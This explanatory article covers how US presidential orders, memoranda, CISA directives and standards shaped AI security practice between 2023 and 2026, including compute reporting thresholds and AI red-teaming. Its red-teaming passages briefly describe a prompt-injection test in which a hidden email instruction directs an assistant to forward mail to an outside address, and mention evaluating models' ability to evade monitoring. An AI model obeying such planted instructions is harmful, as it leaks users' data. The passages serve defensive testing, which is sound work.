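# How government AI policy instruments shape cybersecurity practice for AI systems

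## What are these instruments, and how can an order to agencies change a company's security work?

Governments influence the security of artificial intelligence (AI) through written instruments: laws, regulations, orders to their own agencies, technical standards, and pledges negotiated with companies. These instruments affect how testers attack AI models to find weaknesses, how engineers build and protect the software around the models, and how hospitals, banks and power companies defend themselves against attackers who use AI. Most of them are not addressed to AI companies. In the United States, the best-known ones since 2023 are presidential orders to federal agencies. A president cannot create a new duty for a private company merely by signing such an order, so an order can change a company's security work only through something else, such as an older law, a contract or a published standard.

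The effects of such orders are easier to trace in the United States than elsewhere because it has both issued and withdrawn them within a few years. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ("the 2023 order") on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409 ("the 2026 order"), on AI innovation and security. The European Union instead passed the AI Act, which binds developers directly and which no single official can withdraw.

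### From statute to pledge

A statute is a law that Congress passes. It can bind anyone, including companies, and only Congress can repeal it, although a court can strike it down. A regulation ranks just below a statute. An agency writes it under a power granted by statute, and it binds private firms much as the statute does. The agency can withdraw it, but usually only through the same slow public procedure that produced it. An order to write a regulation does not itself bind companies. Biden's 2023 order, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models. The cloud companies had no duty to comply until Commerce finished those rules.

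A binding operational directive is a security order to civilian federal agencies from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that defends civilian federal networks. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) describes it as a "compulsory direction to an agency" for protecting federal information against a known or reasonably suspected threat. A neighbouring section lets the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, revise or repeal a directive that departs from OMB's own policies. CISA's directives don't cover national security systems or private companies. Its page of *Cybersecurity Directives* lists only "certain federal agencies in the civilian Executive Branch" as bound to act. Directive 26-04, of 10 June 2026, required agencies to fix high-risk software flaws quickly and let them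 defer the rest (CISA, 2026).

An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a primer for members of Congress. Each order must rest on either the president's own constitutional powers or a power delegated by Congress. An order with such a basis has the force of law, and agencies must obey it. The ranking of instruments here is therefore rough, because a president can order CISA to issue a directive, as Trump did in 2026. An order stays in effect after its author leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president changes it. Congress can cancel an order that rests on delegated power, or deny the money to carry it out.

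Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), is an odd example of the limits of such orders. Agencies must now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". But the order binds only the executive branch and cannot amend a statute, as the Hindustan Times pointed out in *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. The definition of artificial intelligence that Congress enacted in 2020 still stands, so agencies now write "super intelligence" in their letters while administering laws that use "artificial intelligence".

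A national security memorandum does a similar job for the military and the intelligence agencies. It has no less legal force than an executive order. Richards cites the Justice Department's view that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance rather than its title. Unlike an executive order, a memorandum must be published only if the president decides that it has general legal effect. The current one on AI is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026 and which calls for a classified annex. The memorandum binds the Department of War (a secondary name for the Defense Department since 2025), the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. A later president can replace it, just as Trump used it to replace Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in the Small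 Wars Journal, interprets that replacement as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

OMB memoranda are more routine documents that set out how agencies should manage and buy technology. The OMB director can replace one with another. Memorandum M-25-21, for example, sets governance requirements for AI in agencies' ordinary, non-military systems. It doesn't bind companies, but a company that sells to those agencies will find its requirements in the sales paperwork.

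Voluntary standards become binding only when a law, a directive or a contract adopts them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, writes the most important ones for AI security, including the AI Risk Management Framework and the Secure Software Development Framework, and it can revise or retire them.

A voluntary pledge has less behind it still, because it rests on the signatories' word. On 29 September 2026 executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the Accord"), which calls for internal controls and outside audits of their models. Trump called it "morally binding", but the text contains no penalties and any signatory could walk away. He set up a federal task force a few days later. Nothing that the White House had released gave that group a role in enforcing the pledge,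 as El Cronista noted in *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*

### What the security work consists of

AI red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs attack an AI system to find flaws before others do. The definition in the 2023 order included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse, as well as break-ins. For example, a red team testing a company's email assistant that runs on a language model might send a test inbox a message with a hidden instruction to forward the last ten emails to an outside address. If the assistant forwards them, the team records the exact wording, the model version and the assistant's permissions so that the developers can reproduce and fix the failure.

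Secure development means building security into software, data and models from design to release and maintenance. Unlike ordinary software, AI systems have model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and altering them can change how it behaves. To guard against alteration, an engineer routinely computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file when training ends and stores it separately. The company's servers then load only files whose fingerprint matches.

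Critical infrastructure is the set of systems, such as power, water, banking and hospitals, whose failure would harm a country's security, economy or health. Attackers can use AI models to find flaws in these systems faster, and operators may install AI tools that have flaws of their own. Much of the defence is routine. For example, a water utility's security team might list every pump controller that can be reached from the internet, move those controllers behind a guarded gateway and schedule the manufacturer's software fix for when the pumps can stop.

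### Six channels from an agency to a company

The most forceful channel is a statute that already gives the president authority over companies, which the president can order an agency to use. No other channel can compel a company that wants nothing from the government. In 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defence. Under it, he ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report, among other things, how they protected their weights and what their red teams had found.

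Purchasing conditions bind only companies that sell to the government, but they can be strict. Under NSPM-11, national security agencies must ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no vendor can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor that now updates its model whenever it likes would need a separate, controlled release process for those customers. Agency heads must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with waivers of at most a year. A week after the signing, the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expected the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements, which the memorandum's text makes likely.

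CISA's Directive 26-04 affects suppliers in the same indirect way. It does not apply to contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with the companies that support or run agency systems, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Courts review the government's use of contracts to influence companies, and in 1996 a federal appeals court threw out an executive order that barred agencies from contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

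Technical standards reach more companies than contracts do because any company can adopt them. In his 2023 order, Biden gave NIST 270 days to extend its Secure Software Development Framework to generative AI. A developer with no federal customers could use the result as a checklist, or a private customer could ask the developer to follow it. Instructions to agencies can also serve as informal standards. When CISA issued Directive 26-04, its acting director, Nick Anderson, said that the agency "strongly encourages all partners" to adopt similar practices (quoted in Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*).

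Testing access lets government specialists examine a company's model and share their findings with the company. The 2026 order set up a voluntary version for models with advanced cyber capabilities, with up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Before the order, NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). To take part, a developer must have a testable model ready earlier than it otherwise might and leave time to act on the findings.

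Companies have a reason to cooperate voluntarily with the government on threat information, because it may know about an attack that they do not. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, and these partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and running joint red-team exercises. The memorandum lists malicious distillation attacks among the dangers. In such an attack, an outsider queries a model on a huge scale and trains a copy on its answers. A company that learns which accounts or query patterns to look for can block them that day, without waiting for a rule.

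The last channel is the expectation of later rules. Biden's order told officials to write voluntary security guidelines for infrastructure operators, then start work on making them mandatory within 240 days of completing them. Operators who believed that timetable had good reason to start following the guidelines early. The Accord also raises the possibility of writing its steps into law over time. The effect depends on whether companies believe that rules are coming, and Trump has weakened that belief by ruling out federal AI regulation. This channel is also the hardest of the six to measure, because companies that move early seldom say they did so for fear of a future rule.

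### Why an order is weak on its own

Section 3 of the 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the testing arrangement and ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot cite that section as the source of a licensing power, but they keep whatever powers they hold under statutes. A developer can decline to hand over a model without breaking the order. On the day of signing, Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that the order did not compel AI companies to share information about their latest models.

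Under another clause, the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. Presidents routinely include this wording, and NSPM-11 has it too. It matters most to the people an order is supposed to help. Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, make security tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. If CISA had missed the deadline, a hospital could not have sued under the order to make it issue them. Only the White House, or Congress through its hearings and budgets, could have pressed the agency.

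The order also depends on funding, because agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning with funds Congress has already granted. The order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the next year's budget. The order also did not fund new research into AI tools that detect flaws, but directed OMB to find out whether any existing grant programme had suitable funds left.

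The best-known weakness of these orders is that a later president can revoke them, and the reversals can go on for decades. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered that most federal contracts require contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in January 2009. Each reversal needed only the president's signature. Congress can stop the cycle by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions orders against Russia, but it rarely does so. Rosen and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, welcomed the 2026 order in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* but concluded that further progress would need targeted legislation.

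### The main US instruments, October 2023 to December 2026

The main federal instruments of these three years all came from the executive branch. Bills that would require testing of AI models before release did not become law. Several of the instruments deal with security only marginally. Three days after revoking the 2023 order, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and in December 2025 he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which targeted state AI laws. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also lists an action plan and an order on ideological bias, both from July 2025.

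Among the most recent entries, Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) covers an order on encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break, and a December statement that builds on it. The latest, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), reports that the Accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

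| Date | Instrument | What it did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order) | Gave agencies AI security tasks; required reports from developers of the largest models | AGORA |
| Oct 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 | Set AI policy for national security agencies; replaced in June 2026 | Small Wars Journal |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | Revoked the 2023 order | Congressional Research Service |
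| 23 Jan 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Made removing barriers to AI development federal policy | Federal Register |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Called for removing regulations that hinder AI | White House |
| July 2025 | Executive order on ideological bias | Restricted which AI models agencies may use | White House |
| Dec 2025 | Executive order on a national AI policy framework | Sought one national policy in place of differing state laws | Federal Register |
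| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 (the 2026 order) | Set up voluntary model review and a software-flaw clearinghouse | Federal Register |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 | Set new AI policy and contract terms for national security agencies | White House |
| 10 June 2026 | Binding Operational Directive 26-04 | Made civilian agencies fix high-risk flaws first | CISA |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14412 | Began moving federal systems to quantum-resistant encryption | Blaze Media |
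| 29 Sept 2026 | The Accord | Six companies pledged internal controls and outside audits | Hindustan Times |
| 29 Sept 2026 | Executive order on "super intelligence" | Changed the term that agencies use for AI | White House |
| 4 Oct 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Created a federal AI task force | El Cronista |
| 2 Dec 2026 | Statement to infrastructure operators | Urged them to harden and modernise their systems | Blaze Media |
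| 3 Dec 2026 | Accord milestones | Set target dates from 31 Dec 2026 to 31 Jan 2027 | CNA |

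## What did the 2023 order require, and what survived its revocation?

Biden's 2023 order affected AI security in two ways. It required a small number of companies to tell the government how they protected and tested their largest models, and it set deadlines for federal agencies to write guidance, risk assessments and draft rules. More of the agency work than the company reporting survived the order's revocation in January 2025. The agencies had finished most of their documents by then, and much of that work stayed in use or was reissued under a new title. The Commerce Department had made the companies report only once and had not finished the rule requiring quarterly reports.

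### What companies had to report and agencies had to write

The reporting duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The definition in AGORA's copy of the order covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One example is a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep ordinary users from accessing such abilities.

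Biden gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from these developers and from companies that intended to join them. They had to report their training plans and how they protected the training process, including against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights and how they protected the weights. If they had red-team results, they had to share them and explain what they had done to fix the problems. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

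The 2023 order required developers only to report on their security and testing. It set no minimum standard for protecting model weights, so a company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. It also did not require companies to run red-team tests. Until NIST issued testing guidance, a developer had to report the results of any tests it had conducted on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, or a model's ability to copy itself, but a developer that had run no such tests had no results to report. The order relied on companies wanting to be able to report good practices.

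The agencies' security tasks were more numerous. The table gives the main ones, with the order's deadlines converted into dates.

| Due | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 28 Jan 2024 | Commerce | Make developers report; propose a rule on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services |
| 28 Jan 2024 | Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure | Assess the risks of AI in their sectors, then repeat the exercise at least once a year |
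| 28 Mar 2024 | Treasury | Publish best practices for financial institutions on AI-specific cybersecurity risks |
| 27 Apr 2024 | Defense and Homeland Security | Complete pilot projects that use AI to find and fix flaws in government software |
| 27 Apr 2024 | Commerce | Propose a rule making foreign resellers of American cloud services verify their customers' identity |
| 26 July 2024 | NIST | Write guidance on secure development and guidelines for red-teaming |
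| 26 July 2024 | Energy | Plan and develop tools and test environments for evaluating models |

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Biden told the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for the reporting duty, and he set a provisional test in the meantime. Developers had to report any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A developer can estimate the number of operations from its plans before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure how dangerous a model is before it exists.

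Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, but gets only 40% of that speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The cluster then performs 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds and uses about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. If the run continues for 150 days, the total reaches about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. The duty then applies, because the run crosses the threshold during its 145th day.

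The order set a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The 20,000 chips in the example reach 2 × 10^19 at full speed, so their owner would need more than five times as many before having to report the cluster. At 40% of full speed, a cluster at the threshold would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models, so the two thresholds fit together reasonably well.

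### The rule that Commerce never finished

Commerce met its first deadline two days early. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning the largest models. The bureau published a proposed rule to make the reports routine, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order.

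The proposal would have required a company to email the bureau each quarter if it was training a model above the 10^26 threshold, acquiring a cluster above the cluster threshold, or planning to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about training, weight protection and red-team results, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying the bureau.

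The bureau also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training a neural network, would count as two operations. A developer that counted the pair as one would have reported half the proper total. In the definition of a large cluster, the bureau raised the minimum speed of the connections between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits a second.

The reporting requirements would have affected few companies. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had reported, that would have been about 330 hours each, which is small for a company that can afford such a training run.

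The legal basis for the reporting requirement was less secure. The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The bureau reasoned that makers of aircraft, missiles and security software increasingly build AI into their products, so the government needs to know which models exist, how reliable they are and how well their developers protect them. This reasoning best supports the questions about cybersecurity, since the military cannot depend on a model that an enemy can disable or manipulate. It is a weaker basis for permanently requiring quarterly reports from companies that may sell nothing to the military. Robusto's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that some Republicans in Congress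 called this use of the act a flawed application of the law. No court ruled on the question, because the bureau never issued a final rule that could be challenged.

Public comments on the proposed reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024, and the Biden administration left office on 20 January 2025 without publishing a final version. On his first day, Trump froze unfinished regulations pending review and revoked the order that the rule was meant to carry out. Commerce's January 2024 draft rule on foreign cloud customers was also never finalized. Trump has not since replaced the reporting duty with another mandatory one. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service described a federal approach that still relied largely on voluntary evaluations and partnerships.

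Under the reporting requirement, the order's strictest security provision, companies had to answer one government survey. The Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing the answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm the national defence. Nobody outside government can therefore tell whether the survey led any company to guard its weights better or test its models more thoroughly.

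### Would the threshold still catch the strongest models?

Even if Commerce had finished the rule, its threshold would have aged quickly, and Commerce itself expected to update it as technology advanced. The threshold also drew criticism from the start. Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

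The best evidence against a threshold of 10^26 operations came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) noted, and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, passed on a clarification from the company that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

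Anthropic might still have been covered by the 2023 order. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, thought that the company's largest models probably did exceed the threshold. Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it had one run above the threshold or one large enough cluster. The bureau could then have asked about "any ongoing or planned activities" involving dual-use models, although it intended the duty for models above the threshold. The threshold would therefore have been better at identifying companies than models. It would have been least effective at identifying a new developer with efficient methods, modest clusters and no single very large run.

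Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. It had accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it supported a California law on frontier models, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. At 10^25, the 20,000-chip run in the example above would become reportable during its 15th day.

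Lowering the threshold helps temporarily, but operations measure effort, while the government cares about abilities. Kaplan's figures show this gap using a different measure. Three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost identical scores at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they reached 130, 133 and 140 points on the company's index of general capability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan proposes judging finished models by their capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next systems. Tests like these are a better guide to danger, but developers can run them only after they have trained a model. Trump's 2026 order took a similar approach, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and no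 count of operations.

### How much the agencies delivered

At the end of 2024, the Biden administration reported that agencies had met their goals under the order, apart from a few deadlines that fell in 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, from the think tank Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), also describes the tasks as "essentially completed" before Biden left, so that the repeal itself "had little substantive impact".

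Counting completed tasks overstates the order's effect, though. Commerce completed its task on foreign cloud customers by proposing a rule that no cloud company ever had to follow. A guidance document likewise counts as complete on the day it is published, whether or not any engineer reads it.

CFR's conclusion also holds better for one-off tasks than for continuing ones. Revoking the order did not undo the Treasury's advice to banks, which was already published. But the infrastructure agencies were supposed to repeat their risk assessments at least annually, and the second round would have been due no later than about a week after the revocation. Commerce was supposed to keep updating the reporting threshold, which badly needed updating by 2026. Trump mostly ended recurring duties like these, the ones that might have kept pace with the technology.

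### What happened to the OMB memoranda

The revocation cancelled Biden's instructions but not what agencies had already done in response to them, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review all of those actions and identify any that might obstruct the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The law firm Hunton could not yet tell which actions would stop, according to its article *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (National Law Review, 2025).

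In the meantime the work slowed without anyone formally cancelling it. Robusto explained that career officials generally stop taking on new work and signing contracts, wind down whatever the reviewers object to, and return to normal only when the new administration has reaffirmed a programme.

The review's most important targets were two memoranda that OMB had issued under Biden's order. M-24-10 (March 2024) set rules for managing the risks of the AI that agencies use, and M-24-18 (October 2024) set rules for buying it. Some accounts describe the memoranda as surviving the revocation and others describe OMB replacing them, because the accounts cover different dates. The memoranda stayed in force on 20 January 2025, and Robusto correctly described them that week as still in effect. But Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise them, and on 3 April 2025, ten days late, OMB replaced them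 with M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The White House (2025) published both and blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

M-25-21 "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. The two new memos "essentially replace" the Biden-era pair, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The law firm Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) traces the change directly to Trump's January instruction.

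Much of the content survived, however. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10's two categories of AI that needed extra care, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", with a single category, "high-impact". Agencies must still test high-impact systems before using them, assess their likely effects and keep monitoring them. They must also still have a chief AI officer. FAS, a science policy think tank, found similar elements in the two memoranda but described the newer one as more flexible and more dependent on each agency's own choices. An agency security team that had built a testing routine in 2024 could therefore keep most of it, though a team without one faced less pressure to start.

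This continuity exists partly because the policy began before Biden. Trump signed two orders on trustworthy AI in his first term, and Brookings traces risk-based principles and agencies' inventories of their AI systems to those orders.

### What Trump brought back

Executive Order 14179 contained no security tasks, but it commissioned an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan mainly aims to build AI faster and with fewer rules, but several of its recommendations return to security work that Biden had ordered. It calls on the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where infrastructure operators can share information about threats to AI. It assigns the federal testing centre at NIST to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also recommends that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA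 only from suppliers that screen their orders, similar to a condition Biden attached to life-science funding in 2023.

The plan also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, but it keeps the framework as the reference document. It has no equivalent of the 2023 order's reporting duty and does not require developers to send the federal government any information.

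When Trump revoked the 2023 order, he left in place two orders that Biden had signed in January 2025, one on AI data centres and one on cybersecurity, as Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* pointed out. The cybersecurity order included research programmes on using AI for cyber defence and on designing secure AI systems. Trump amended that order in June 2025 but kept part of it, and he revoked the data centre order a month later.

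The 2026 order continued in the same direction. The Congressional Research Service found some of its tasks similar to those in the 2023 order, within an apparent shift from AI safety (such as making models act in line with human values) to AI security (protecting AI from attack). Both orders promoted AI for cyber defence. Biden's ordered pilot projects that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software, and Trump's ordered agencies to expand AI-enabled defensive tools. The orders differ more on access to companies' models, because Trump's invites developers to hand over information that Biden's compelled them to provide.

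### Why some items outlasted the order

A common explanation is that a policy survives the revocation of its order when a statute, a standing agency or a company's own interest supports it. The outcomes for the 2023 order's main items differ enough to test this explanation.

| Item | What it rested on | What happened after 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports by developers | A power under the Defense Production Act | Ended: Trump froze the draft rule and revoked the order behind it |
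| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Emergency economic powers | Stalled: Trump froze the draft rule |
| Yearly infrastructure risk assessments | The order | Ended as a presidential requirement |
| M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | A 2020 law that requires such guidance | Rewritten as M-25-21 in April 2025 |
| M-24-18, on buying AI | OMB's authority over agencies | Rewritten as M-25-22 in April 2025 |
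| National Security Memorandum 25 | The president's own powers | Untouched until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 |
| US AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department's existing authority | Renamed in 2025; it continued testing models |
| NIST's guidance on generative AI | NIST's standing role | Untouched by the revocation |
| Research computing pilot | The National Science Foundation | Continued, with support in the AI Action Plan |
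| Companies' voluntary commitments | The companies' word | Untouched by the revocation |

A statute protects a policy from a change of president when it imposes a duty, and even then it protects the policy's existence more than its content. Commerce based its proposed reporting rule on the Defense Production Act and its proposed cloud rule on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and neither rule became final. Both acts allow a president to collect information or impose conditions but don't require him to. The AI in Government Act of 2020, by contrast, requires the OMB director to give agencies guidance on AI and update it every two years. Trump could have OMB rewrite M-24-10, but withdrawing it without a replacement would have left OMB short of what Congress required.

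Final regulations are harder to undo than proposed ones for a similar reason. In January 2025, Hunton's lawyers were unsure whether the revocation would affect rules based partly on the 2023 order, such as a Department of Health and Human Services rule on algorithm transparency in health software. But the revocation alone could not end a final rule. If Commerce had finalized the reporting rule in early 2024 instead of proposing it that September, Trump's officials would have had to repeal it, and explain why, before the reporting duty ended.

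The explanation fits standing agencies better. The AI Safety Institute sat within NIST under authority that the Commerce Department already had, as Robusto explained, so the revocation did not close it. Many people had assumed that the order created the institute, which Commerce announced the day after Biden signed it. Robusto expected the institute to be renamed at the very least, and it was within months. But an agency's own authority allows a program to continue without guaranteeing that it will. Commerce kept the institute but let both draft rules lapse, so the wishes of the people running an agency matter as much as its legal basis.

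Companies' interests seem to have helped the institute as well. More than 45 groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had supported writing it into law. Robusto had a stake in this account, since his organisation helped lead the coalition. Still, the companies' lobbying for a federal testing body is good evidence that they see some use in it, and no comparable coalition defended the quarterly reports. Companies' interests explain less about why the voluntary commitments on security testing and information sharing, which 16 companies had made to the Biden administration, survived the revocation. Those commitments had never depended on the order, though whether the companies kept them is a separate question.

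National Security Memorandum 25 lasted more than sixteen months into Trump's term, although no statute required it, it came directly out of the 2023 order, and he could have cancelled it with a signature. CFR had suggested a reason in January 2025, namely that the memorandum already promoted the faster adoption of AI by the military and intelligence agencies that Trump wanted. That shared aim protected it as long as he had no replacement of his own.

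## How have government orders changed the red-teaming of AI models?

US presidential orders have affected which government offices test AI models and how much the public learns from the tests, but it is much harder to show that they changed how thoroughly companies test their own models. The federal testing centre kept examining unreleased models after Trump revoked the 2023 order, and by May 2026 it had agreements with at least five developers, up from two under Biden. In June, days after Trump signed the 2026 order, White House officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

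### What the 2023 order meant by red-teaming

Biden's order defined AI red-teaming as structured testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often with the developer's help and under controlled conditions. Under that definition, a chatbot that gives women worse loan advice than men has a flaw even if its servers are secure.

Trump revoked the order in 2025, but its wording is still in use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives a working definition that matches the order's almost phrase for phrase. The paper also traces the term's older meaning from the Prussian army's war games of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, to the 1980s, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, formed red teams to probe the security of classified systems.

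A cyber red team still acts as an attacker, and its target is a whole organisation. If a bank hires one, the two sides first agree on rules of engagement, such as which systems the team must leave alone. The team then scans for weaknesses, tricks a clerk into giving up a password and works its way from machine to machine towards the payment system. The bank learns which weaknesses the team could exploit and whether its own defenders noticed anything. An AI red team at the same bank would more likely try thousands of prompts on the customer chatbot to make it reveal someone else's balance. This would reveal a lot about the chatbot but not whether staff can be tricked into giving up a password.

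*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference using an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none described planning the engagement, scanning for ways in or breaking into the ordinary software. The cyber papers covered more of those stages, but none described an attack on an AI component. Published papers may not represent what commercial teams do, but the gap is too wide to be explained only by which work gets published.

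### Are tests of single models too narrow?

Majumdar and colleagues think AI red-teaming has lost part of the original military practice, which was to challenge a plan before anyone committed to it. Many AI companies instead test something they have already built. The researchers propose red-teaming at seven stages, from a product's conception to its retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the task needs AI at all.

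Sinha and colleagues object on more practical grounds that a team that examines only the model is not imitating an attacker, because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is a model or a database. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Engineers can also build a secure system around an insecure part, which matters for AI because many model flaws have no known fix. Researchers have made little progress in over a decade of work on doctored images that fool image classifiers, while a programmer can often fix an ordinary bug by changing a few lines of code. If the bank cannot train its chatbot to resist every trick, it can still prevent the chatbot from opening any account except that of the customer who has logged in. A red team that tests only the model would not check for this safeguard.

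Some researchers want to keep the two fields separate. They think AI differs so much from other software that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young field, and they want separate centres for reporting AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers ignore the distinction. That argument is convincing for products like the bank's chatbot, but less so for a danger such as help with making a chemical weapon, where the model's answer is the harm and there may be no surrounding network to attack.

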